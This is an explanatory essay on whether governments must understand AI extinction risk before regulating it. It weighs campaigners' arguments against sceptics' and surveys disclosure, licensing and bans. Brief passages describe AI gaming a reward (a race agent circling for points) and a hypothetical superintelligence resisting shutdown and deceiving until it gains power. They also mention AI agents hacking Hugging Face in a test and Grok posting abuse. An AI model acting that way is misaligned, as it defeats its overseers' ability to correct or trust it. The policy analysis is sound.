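# Must Governments Understand AI Existential Risk Before They Can Regulate It? The Argument, and the Gap Between Company Action and Legal Restraint

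## What governments are asked to understand, and what regulation would restrain

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Many campaigners and some researchers hold that governments cannot regulate this risk effectively until they understand it. Critics answer that the evidence is too weak to justify legislation, that useful rules don't require agreement about extinction, or that money and international rivalry hold regulation back more than ignorance does. Part of the dispute is about words, because "understand" and "regulate" can each mean several things.

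Most of the warnings concern superintelligence. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining it as a computer system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. No such system exists yet. Researchers keep to this narrow sense, but others have lately used the word more loosely. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that artificial intelligence was now "officially called super intelligence", as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026).

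Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey on which more than 100 independent experts advised, defines general-purpose models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Models keep improving, so a rule written for the strongest models of one year will cover ordinary ones a few years later unless someone updates it.

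### How AI could cause extinction

Campaigners put the most stress on loss of control, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises as an AI system operating beyond anyone's control, with control expensive or even impossible to regain. The argument starts from an ordinary engineering fault, in which developers give a system a goal, or a reward that stands in for one, and the system meets it as written but not as intended. Brookings describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a computer race. The agent went in circles picking up points instead of trying to win. The damage there was confined to the game, but a system far more capable than people could pursue a badly specified goal across a whole economy. It might also resist attempts to stop it, because staying switched on would serve almost any goal it had. It would need neither malice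 nor consciousness to do these things. Recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would leave people less time to notice the fault.

In catastrophic misuse, the AI does what its user wants, and the user wants mass death or does not care about causing it. The usual worry is that a model with expert knowledge could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, which once required trained specialists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists misuse by malicious actors among the dangers of building superintelligence too early, along with misaligned systems and geopolitical instability. A lawmaker can support controls on misuse without having a view on whether such a weapon could kill everyone, rather than a great many people.

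The best-known warning is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. It called reducing the danger of AI-caused extinction "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were warning about their own products. Meta's leaders did not sign. The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, and no request for a particular law. This probably made it easier to sign, but it also means that a government can agree with all of it and still not know what to do next.

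### Awareness, conviction and competence

A government that "understands" existential risk might have awareness, conviction, or competence. Awareness is knowing that serious people say AI could cause extinction, and roughly why. Conviction is believing the risk is real enough to justify costly measures. Competence is the technical and administrative ability to judge AI systems and enforce rules on them. An hour's briefing can create awareness and may create conviction, but it won't create competence, which requires funding and recruitment.

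Trump has heard the warning about AI existential risk but does not believe it. On 14 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he dismissed the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a hoax. He was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who had asked for more government oversight, and he had met OpenAI's Sam Altman the week before.

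The same administration has considerable competence in testing AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that does this testing, works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). South Korea's AI Safety Institute, by contrast, has loss of control within its mandate. CAISI's staff can measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon regardless of the president's views on extinction risk.

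The nearest example of conviction without competence comes from the same month. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the text on the Finnish president's website, warned of "serious risks to safety and security". A day later, President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly that "we must build the capacity to audit these models" (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), an admission that states do not yet have enough of that capacity. But a signature or a speech is weak evidence of conviction. In the same speech, Macron said that France intended to take part in the race to develop frontier models.

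On the precondition view, governments must understand existential risk from AI before they can regulate it effectively. ControlAI, a non-profit that briefs lawmakers about extinction, is among the view's most active proponents. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, calls building awareness "the necessary first step for any meaningful action on superintelligence", and argues that countries without "genuine understanding and conviction" will not bear the real costs. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, also from ControlAI, gives "basic awareness" as the main bottleneck to an international prohibition. The group therefore uses "awareness" for anything from having heard of the risk to being persuaded by it, and Trump's posts fall between the two.

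The strength of the view depends on what "precondition" means. If understanding is necessary for any effective rule, then one such rule from a legislature that never accepted the extinction risk would refute the view. A more modest version holds that only strong measures, such as a ban, require understanding. Andrea's reasoning supports this version better than the strict one, because it is about the burden a measure imposes, and a light rule can pass without much conviction. The weakest version holds only that understanding makes good laws more likely or faster to pass. Few people would deny that, but it gives no reason to prioritize briefings over, say, hiring testers.

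### What legal restraint would involve

Regulatory restraint here means legal limits on AI companies. A company's promise that no law enforces is a voluntary commitment, however firmly it is worded. Microsoft published a code of conduct on human control of AI in September 2026, and it can rewrite that code unless a law prevents it. Legal limits vary in form and differ greatly in the burden they place on companies and states.

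Disclosure is the least demanding kind of regulation. A company has to publish how it tests for severe risks and report serious incidents, and the state needs little more than an office to read the reports. Complying takes staff time, causes some embarrassment and may expose trade secrets. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that firms often resist transparency because they see it as a threat to their commercial advantage.

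Testing is more burdensome because outsiders examine the model itself and a bad result can delay a release. The state has to employ people who can do this work or find others it trusts to do it. Currie and colleagues note that many regulators lack the expertise.

Under licensing, a company may not proceed until an official agrees. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), head of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks for licences before development and again before release, with companies guaranteeing that their systems are controllable and safe. Aguirre would back the licences with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. An official who refuses a licence may be blocking a product worth billions, and has to be able to defend the refusal.

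Limits on development apply even to models that no customer ever uses. Aguirre wants a halt to recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher and colleagues propose that states agree to stop dangerous advances until development can continue without the risks, while people keep using today's safe applications. Under any of these plans, companies would lose revenue they are counting on, and each state would need a way to check that its rivals were limiting development too.

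A ban on superintelligence requires the largest sacrifice, because a country that adopts it gives up the hoped-for benefits as well as avoiding the danger. ControlAI wants national laws against developing superintelligence and treaties modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, enforced by inspections and sanctions. A government that signed such a treaty would have to be willing to impose those sanctions, possibly on a trading partner.

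The ordering is rough, since a licensing office that never refuses anyone restrains a company less than a testing regime with a six-month queue. Still, it indicates which kind of understanding each measure needs. Disclosure needs little of any kind. Testing and licensing need competence, which a government could build for cybersecurity alone. Limits on development and bans would require a country to give up money, and perhaps military advantage, to prevent something that has never happened. A government seems unlikely to do that without conviction about the risk.

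### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Any of these measures takes time to write, and the models change in the meantime. The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Some lag is normal, and Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* reserves the term for cases where the lag becomes unreasonable. Currie and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example. Within months of its release in late 2022, people were using it in education, law and healthcare. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and the EU sped up its negotiations on the AI Act to deal with the kind of model behind it.

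Regulators cause part of the lag on purpose. Margan explains that they wait to avoid stifling a technology that is still taking shape, and because a new technology may fail before a rule would be useful. Procedure adds more delay. American officials usually spend many months or years drafting a rule before they show it to the public, then take comments and revise it. Companies can also add to the lag by growing so quickly in a legal grey area that their users become a lobby and a ban becomes politically impossible, a strategy Margan associates with Uber. AI is also difficult to regulate because the same product carries different risks in different uses. Currie and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that someone repurposes to give mental health advice.

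ABC News reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he worried a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. He may well be wrong, and his company has an interest in how the rules are written. But if he is right, a rule on that timetable that officials began drafting the day he published might not reach public comment in time.

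Passing laws faster would not fully solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained that a technology is easy to control early in its life, but nobody can yet foresee its harms well enough to know what to control. By the time the harms are plain, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Because of this "Collingridge dilemma", even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would not know what to control early on. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

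Collingridge advised proceeding by trial and error: keep technologies flexible, take small steps, and learn quickly while mistakes still do little harm. This advice fails for an irreversible harm such as extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the error. When a drug turns out to be dangerous, the harm is terrible but limited, and regulators can use what they learn to write a better rule. Conclusive evidence of an extinction risk would arrive only with the extinction itself, so waiting for proof means accepting the outcome that the rule was supposed to prevent. This is why people who take the risk seriously want binding limits even when the evidence would not be enough to justify them for an ordinary product.

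The argument alone does not settle the case for early rules, because it would justify restricting anything for which someone can describe a fatal outcome. The case also depends on likelihood, and assessments of that are cautious. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* found only weak plausibility for such scenarios, though it supports continued monitoring. A UN scientific report of September 2026 warned, in Borenstein's summary, of a "slight but real potential" for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Much also depends on whether smaller failures come first. If AI systems escape control in limited ways before any system could do so permanently, regulators can learn from failures that cause bearable harm, and they can still use Collingridge's method. In July 2026 AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI, which looks like a warning of this kind,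 though the next failure may be larger.

### The position in December 2026

The leading companies now release new models every few months. The EU and some US states have binding rules for developers of the most capable models, while the US Congress has several bills before it but has passed no frontier AI law. At the international level, there are mostly declarations. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands on 10 November, the signatories affirm a "common responsibility" for safe AI and add that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI moves towards building itself without human control, and proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency next year, according to the Prime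 Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had briefed him on the growing risks. It believes current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, but his announcement included no law that would oblige them to accept.

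## The view that lawmakers must grasp extinction risk before they can regulate it

Most people who hold the precondition view want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and their argument is easiest to follow as an argument about what a ban would take. ControlAI has organised its campaigning around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, reach much the same position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. None of them numbers the steps, but their writings together give roughly this argument:

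1. Preventing superintelligence is very costly to the states that attempt it.
2. States accept costs of that size only from a conviction that superintelligence could cause extinction.
3. Few decision-makers have this conviction.
4. So campaigners have to build it before effective regulation is possible.

A ban would mean lost growth. ControlAI expects it to slow general-purpose AI considerably at the very least, and a country that adopted one might then have to pay or pressure others to join. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that a partial ban would be of little use, because a superintelligence from a data centre in Iceland could kill people anywhere, and closing 5% of the world's AI research would delay the outcome slightly without saving 5% of the victims. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore put the specialised chips behind large AI models into a limited number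 of data centres under international supervision. Yudkowsky accepts that the signatories might have to destroy a rogue data centre with a conventional airstrike, even one in nuclear-armed North Korea. Concern about deepfakes seems unlikely to persuade a government to agree to that.

ControlAI bases its case for the second premise on its account of how governments work. The executive branch negotiates treaties, but its officials seldom take a bold position by themselves. They respond to colleagues, family, the news, the legislature and the polls, and will push through a difficult measure only if pressure comes from many of these sources at once. A small faction asking for the same thing would meet "a strong immune reaction". The pressure also has to be about extinction in particular, because at every stage somebody will propose an easier half-measure, and people with only a vague dislike of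 AI will have no reason to refuse it. ControlAI therefore puts awareness first, and in its impact report (2026) it hopes for a group of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as they take nuclear war.

The organisation follows its own advice. It campaigned against deepfakes early on, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk. If its staff spend time promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons, it counts this as a failure.

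### What lawmakers know, and what they believe

The third premise was plausible in the middle of 2025. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that in June of that year Congress generally did not seem to believe AI companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. This is the impression of one unnamed policy adviser whom Yudkowsky and Soares know, not a survey finding, and they allow for "some important exceptions". If the adviser is right, the problem was disbelief and not only ignorance, since the companies had stated their aim openly. Policymakers whom Yudkowsky and Soares met in Washington often thought the companies had their AIs under control, while people in the industry said that regulation would fix the problem. The page also suggests that a politician who talks about winning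 the AI race may only have better chatbots in mind.

Another page of the supplement, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, identifies understanding as "the major impediment" to people recognising the threat. It also collects statements that politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025. One of them called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now".

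ControlAI's simpler diagnosis is that nobody has told lawmakers about the risk. Its staff have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and most of those lawmakers had never had anyone explain extinction risk to them or heard of the Center for AI Safety's statement. ControlAI blames experts and company leaders who soften the message. When a US senator asked Sam Altman whether his earlier warning about a threat to humanity's existence had really been about jobs, Altman talked about jobs without correcting the senator.

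In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's approach, goes further. He divides the work into getting attention, giving information, persuading, and prompting action, and says that ControlAI more or less skips persuasion because it is "literally the easiest step", since people already care about staying alive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, gives reasons to doubt this. People avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with information unconnected to their own lives. A lawmaker in a private meeting can't avoid the subject as easily as someone scrolling past an advert, but can still agree politely and then do nothing.

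A commenter on Alfour's post made this objection more precisely, by separating "fake" political actions from "real" ones. The commenter argued that information might be enough to get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that campaigners would have to persuade them of the worldview behind a law to get one that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that the aim is a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. That plan is reasonable, but the third premise is about conviction, while the meetings mostly reveal a lack of awareness, and a briefing that informs lawmakers may not convince them.

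The claim that few American lawmakers have heard the warning is also harder to defend now. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that growing numbers of them called for new rules in September 2026, after two Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 of the 100 senators in the next Congress, and 120 of the 435 House members, who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Amram had the AI model Claude grade the statements, then checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of those for the House. "Catastrophic" is a broader term than "extinction", and it is easy for a politician to make a statement. But even if only half the count is right, awareness is no longer rare in Congress, so a lack of it can't be the whole reason there is still no federal law.

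### Why private belief is not enough

Lawmakers may believe in the risk without knowing that their colleagues do. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators privately fear extinction from AI, but each thinks that only ten colleagues agree. Each expects that speaking up would damage their reputation and achieve nothing, so all 60 keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the estimate of ten. Publishing the 60 names would make their shared fear common knowledge, which would change the politics even if nobody's view of AI changed.

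Something like this seems to have happened in Washington. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) reported that some members of Congress had praised the forthcoming book in private, but none was yet willing to endorse it publicly. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares adds that officials who already agree cannot solve the problem until far more officials join them, in the United States and abroad.

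This is why ControlAI puts so much effort into collecting signatures. At the end of a briefing, its staff ask the lawmaker to support a public statement. Each name makes it a little safer for the next lawmaker to sign, and a long list in one country helps staff get a hearing in another. They also count the speeches, articles and interviews in which lawmakers they have briefed mention AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, by ControlAI's lead in Canada, writing as Ishual (2026), describes how he or she has tried to start a "preference cascade", in which people reveal an opinion they have been hiding once enough others have done so. Over 40 Canadian parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign there. Other campaigners have the same aim. *The perpetual technological cage* quotes an open statement whose declared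 purpose is "to create common knowledge" of opposition to a rush to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky applies the idea to states. He argues that a ban is least likely to need force if the great powers make clear to each other, and to everyone outside the treaty, that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using their armies. If the American and Chinese governments were alarmed only in private, each would still suspect the other of cheating.

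The effect of a signature depends on the wording of the statement. Signatories of ControlAI's British statement agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not for a ban. A colleague who reads the list learns that these people want regulation, but not that they would give up economic growth for it. (In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers did ask the prime minister to back a ban, but the government refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.) Publishing a list early is also risky, because a short one shows lawmakers how few of their colleagues agree.

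### How rules against lesser harms could backfire

Around 2023, Mikhail Samin argued in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that campaigners can make extinction harder to prevent if they begin with rules lawmakers already want, such as rules against AI-assisted bioweapons, and bring up extinction later. Campaigners might prefer this approach because convincing lawmakers of the extinction risk is slow.

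Samin's example begins with advocates persuading lawmakers that AI models must not help anyone make a bioweapon, that users must not be able to jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their safety rules), and that companies must be able to explain what their models do. Lawmakers pass rules on all three, and AI development appears to slow down.

The companies then treat the rules as engineering problems. OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks in GPT-6, a hypothetical model when Samin wrote. Anthropic develops and sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. The companies now satisfy the law, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may become. They keep scaling, which means training ever larger models with ever more computing power, and rely on a complicated oversight system to keep the results under control. The system begins to pursue its own goals, and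 soon everyone is dead, even though no company has broken a rule.

Lawmakers could tighten the law before it came to that, but Samin thinks this would be harder than passing the right law to begin with. They would have to keep taking the advocates' advice after the bill had passed the stage for it, and accept that there was another danger, quite different from the one they had legislated against. They would have to keep trusting people who had concealed their main worry all along. They would also have to win over everyone who had supported the law for its stated purpose, while the AI companies opposed the change. Many of those supporters would have agreed to wait a little for the economic benefits of AI, until companies fixed the jailbreaks. Advocates would now be telling them that the jailbreaks were fixed but their country still could not have the benefits, for an unrelated reason.

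Samin would explain the danger of extinction from the start. Samin argues that certain groups would produce regulation to prevent it if every member were worried and knew that all the others were too. This is the common knowledge argument again, with the added claim that campaigning on something else uses up the chance to make it.

The example shows convincingly that a law against jailbreaks does not prevent superintelligence. Samin's stronger claim, that such a law makes a better law less likely, needs evidence from actual legislation, and the post contains none. The nearest real case is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature weakened and passed and the governor then vetoed. Soares had advised the drafters, some of them friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that this advice was wrong, since the bill had been slightly too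 controversial and might have survived if it had been watered down a little more. Soares concluded that politicians had taken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. Soares admits that the episode fits both readings.

Samin has since moved away from the post. After talking to people who work in policy, Samin wrote in a comment that it might be fine to mention other risks "to get you into the room" and then raise existential ones. Samin also warned that lawmakers who respond to a cold approach may have little real interest, and that the effort they make afterwards is a better measure of it. This warning is relevant to ControlAI, which began its British campaign with cold emails. In a later note, Samin reported changing position again and said that the post and the comment "don't fully represent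 my current views". The argument is therefore best treated as one that others still use, not as Samin's current opinion.

Soares still held the strict version of this view in 2025, arguing that people notice when someone argues from a concern that is not their main one, and trust that person less. In Soares's experience, frank talk about superintelligence is also better received, and there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually. Soares describes a dinner where guests worried about AI talked about terrorists using it. An elected official replied that they instead feared AI that improved itself and wiped everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. However, politicians who have dinner with Soares are probably not typical.

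### Objections and replies

Some of those who replied to Samin thought even poor rules would help. They argued that a law on jailbreaks gets legislators used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight, and gives advocates experience and contacts they can use later. One of them supposed there was an 80% chance that AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from early accidents. Modest rules might have a 50% chance of working in that case and none if AI improves faster, which makes 40% overall (0.8 × 0.5). A strategy with a 5% chance in either case is much worse.

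The numbers are only illustrative, but with those success rates, modest rules remain the better choice as long as the chance of slow progress is above 10%. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to dispute the 50%, as Samin does. Samin argues that early accidents would encourage governments to keep dangerous AI away from criminals but also to invest in it themselves. They would still see AI as a gun that "can kill but also spill out money", and would have no reason to forbid it unless somebody had explained that it could act by itself. ControlAI similarly says that half-measures absorb the pressure for a ban. Neither explains why learning to inspect AI companies would make a government worse at enforcing a ban later, and the experience would presumably help.

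A more serious objection is that the warnings themselves could start a race. To explain why superintelligence is dangerous, a campaigner has to explain how powerful it would be, and some listeners will want it. Samin worried about this too, expecting intelligence agencies to hear the points about capabilities "ten times louder" than the points about danger. There are precedents. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI partly out of fear of what AI might do. More recently, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

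MIRI's *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* answers that it makes no difference who wins the race to superintelligence. Nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, so the winner would die along with everyone else. ControlAI adds that countries' interests coincide as long as the risk of extinction is significant, and that hardly anyone would choose to take that risk after thinking it through. Soares found Vance's answer encouraging because Vance was at least discussing the real problem.

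These replies work on a listener who accepts the whole message. Someone who comes away believing that superintelligence is coming, but not that it would be uncontrollable, has more reason to race than before the meeting. If official positions follow broad social currents, as ControlAI thinks, a single ambitious official can't easily turn a warning into an arms programme. But Roosevelt began one without a public debate. The strongest reply to the objection is that an AI race is already under way. The US government titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and its main rival is China, so a warning might speed up their competition but could hardly start it.

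A lawmaker may also be convinced and then have nothing to vote for. Alfour acknowledges that most representatives can do little alone, and that finding a concrete action for each of them takes a lot of work. Samin's comment recommends opening the conversation with a proposed bill. Those who hold the view reply that drafts exist. MIRI has published the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. ControlAI prepares legal definitions, outlines of treaties and national bills, which it expects negotiators to change. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) lists both groups' drafts and wants Congress to have something ambitious ready in case a serious accident creates the political will to pass it. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026) takes a similar view of safety practices, quoting the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks that about 40 fairly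 easy measures would deal with much of the danger of misaligned AI but doubts that companies have the time or willingness to adopt them.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how understanding can improve a proposal. When some politicians asked for an opinion on their plan to ban new data centres in the United States until there were sensible regulations, Yudkowsky told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a clause against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky says only that the conversation "plausibly" had an effect, and the plan has not become law. The politicians already wanted to restrict AI for other reasons. If the conversation did influence them, what they learned about extinction changed where the restriction would apply.

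### The premise that carries the most weight

The first premise is hard to deny for a worldwide ban, though it isn't true of light rules such as disclosure. The third is a matter of counting, and the count has been changing. The argument depends most on the second, that only a conviction about extinction will make states bear the costs. But states take expensive measures for many reasons. A government with no opinion about extinction might want to stop superintelligence because it feared that a rival would use it to win a war. ControlAI's own British statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, presumably because that worries people who find extinction far-fetched.

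Argument alone may not convince lawmakers of extinction risk. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons, despite hating each other, because the leaders of both countries expected to suffer in a nuclear war. They had also seen what the bomb did to two cities. One person who replied to Samin doubted that anyone would commit to something drastic "on purely theoretical grounds", and valued talk about extinction mainly as a way to prepare governments to respond sensibly to a first disaster. If that is right, briefings are useful before a disaster, but they won't produce the conviction that the second premise requires.

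Even if conviction is necessary, it may not be enough. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed development, and notes that federal policy has since removed barriers for the industry. ControlAI could fairly answer that wanting rules differs from fearing extinction. Yet ControlAI itself sees only about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban with a budget of $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. It says these figures are mostly "gut feeling", and success would still require either China's participation or a coalition strong enough to deter the countries that stayed out.

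## The view that the evidence is too weak to base law on

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI well enough to justify limiting people's freedom. They think a well-informed government would reject extinction risk as a reason to restrict AI development, whereas campaigners such as ControlAI assume that a government which understood the risk would act to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call the danger a hoax, as Trump did, or want governments to do nothing.

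Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay on their own website. A government that restricts companies because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to the public, while a horse-racing tipster owes no explanation because people can ignore the odds he gives. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and alter. People would lose access to these models in exchange for protection against a danger they may have good reason to doubt.

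### No comparable cases and no tested theory

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. It is harder to choose a class for political events. A forecaster who wanted to know whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these indicates whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

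A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help physicists estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, and sceptics can check both steps. The nearest equivalent for AI combines an assumption that a machine would need about as many computations as a human brain with a guess at how many computations a brain performs. Even if both were right, they would not help anyone judge whether people could control the machine.

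### What a forecaster's record can show

That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, tried to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

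| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can rely on the forecasters with the best records, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event. They also show that a forecaster can have a good record and still habitually exaggerate tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster reports the true probability of every event, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. On the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy, their averages differ by something of the order of 0.01², or 1 in 10,000. Each would have to make around 100 million forecasts (1/0.01⁴) before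 a gap that small could be distinguished from luck. On the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion (1/0.01⁶).

This calculation averages over all forecasts, which makes the habit look harder to detect than it is. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events that are really one in a million, probably none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). But forecasts of 300 rare events of other kinds would still reveal little about AI, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

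Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting. Policymakers also struggle to interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist even though her estimate was 15%. Taking the numbers literally leads to drastic policies, since a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify almost any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason to believe in God.

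Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against anyone who tells a legislature that the risk is 10% and can't explain where the figure came from. It is weaker against people who argue without figures. The Center for AI Safety's statement contains no probability, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue from how they expect a superintelligence to behave. Their theory is untested, but a critic still has to find the mistake in it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. But as a commenter on their essay pointed out, if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies raise it.

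### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give their reasons for that confidence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In their view, the danger comes when a capable system also acquires power, and people can prevent that. Organisations try out a new system on unimportant work first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole the paperclips or broke traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations would never let a system that took instructions so literally make important decisions. A more deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but Narayanan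 and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate that nuclear war has a 10% chance in the next decade is different, because it reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation is unlikely to settle it. Because they consider misalignment speculative, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research and monitor how people use AI before restricting it.

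Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a compromise between the two camps to work, because each camp's defences can make the other's problem worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which worries them more. They prefer "resilience", a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, supported by measures such as early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. A review in the online law journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. So they would have governments regulate AI in many ways, but not limit its development to prevent extinction.

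The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects the least careful organisations to set the pace. Shortly before this reply, an untested update had led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. Grok controlled nothing important, but the episode is some evidence against the claim that companies shut down and redesign a system that misbehaves.

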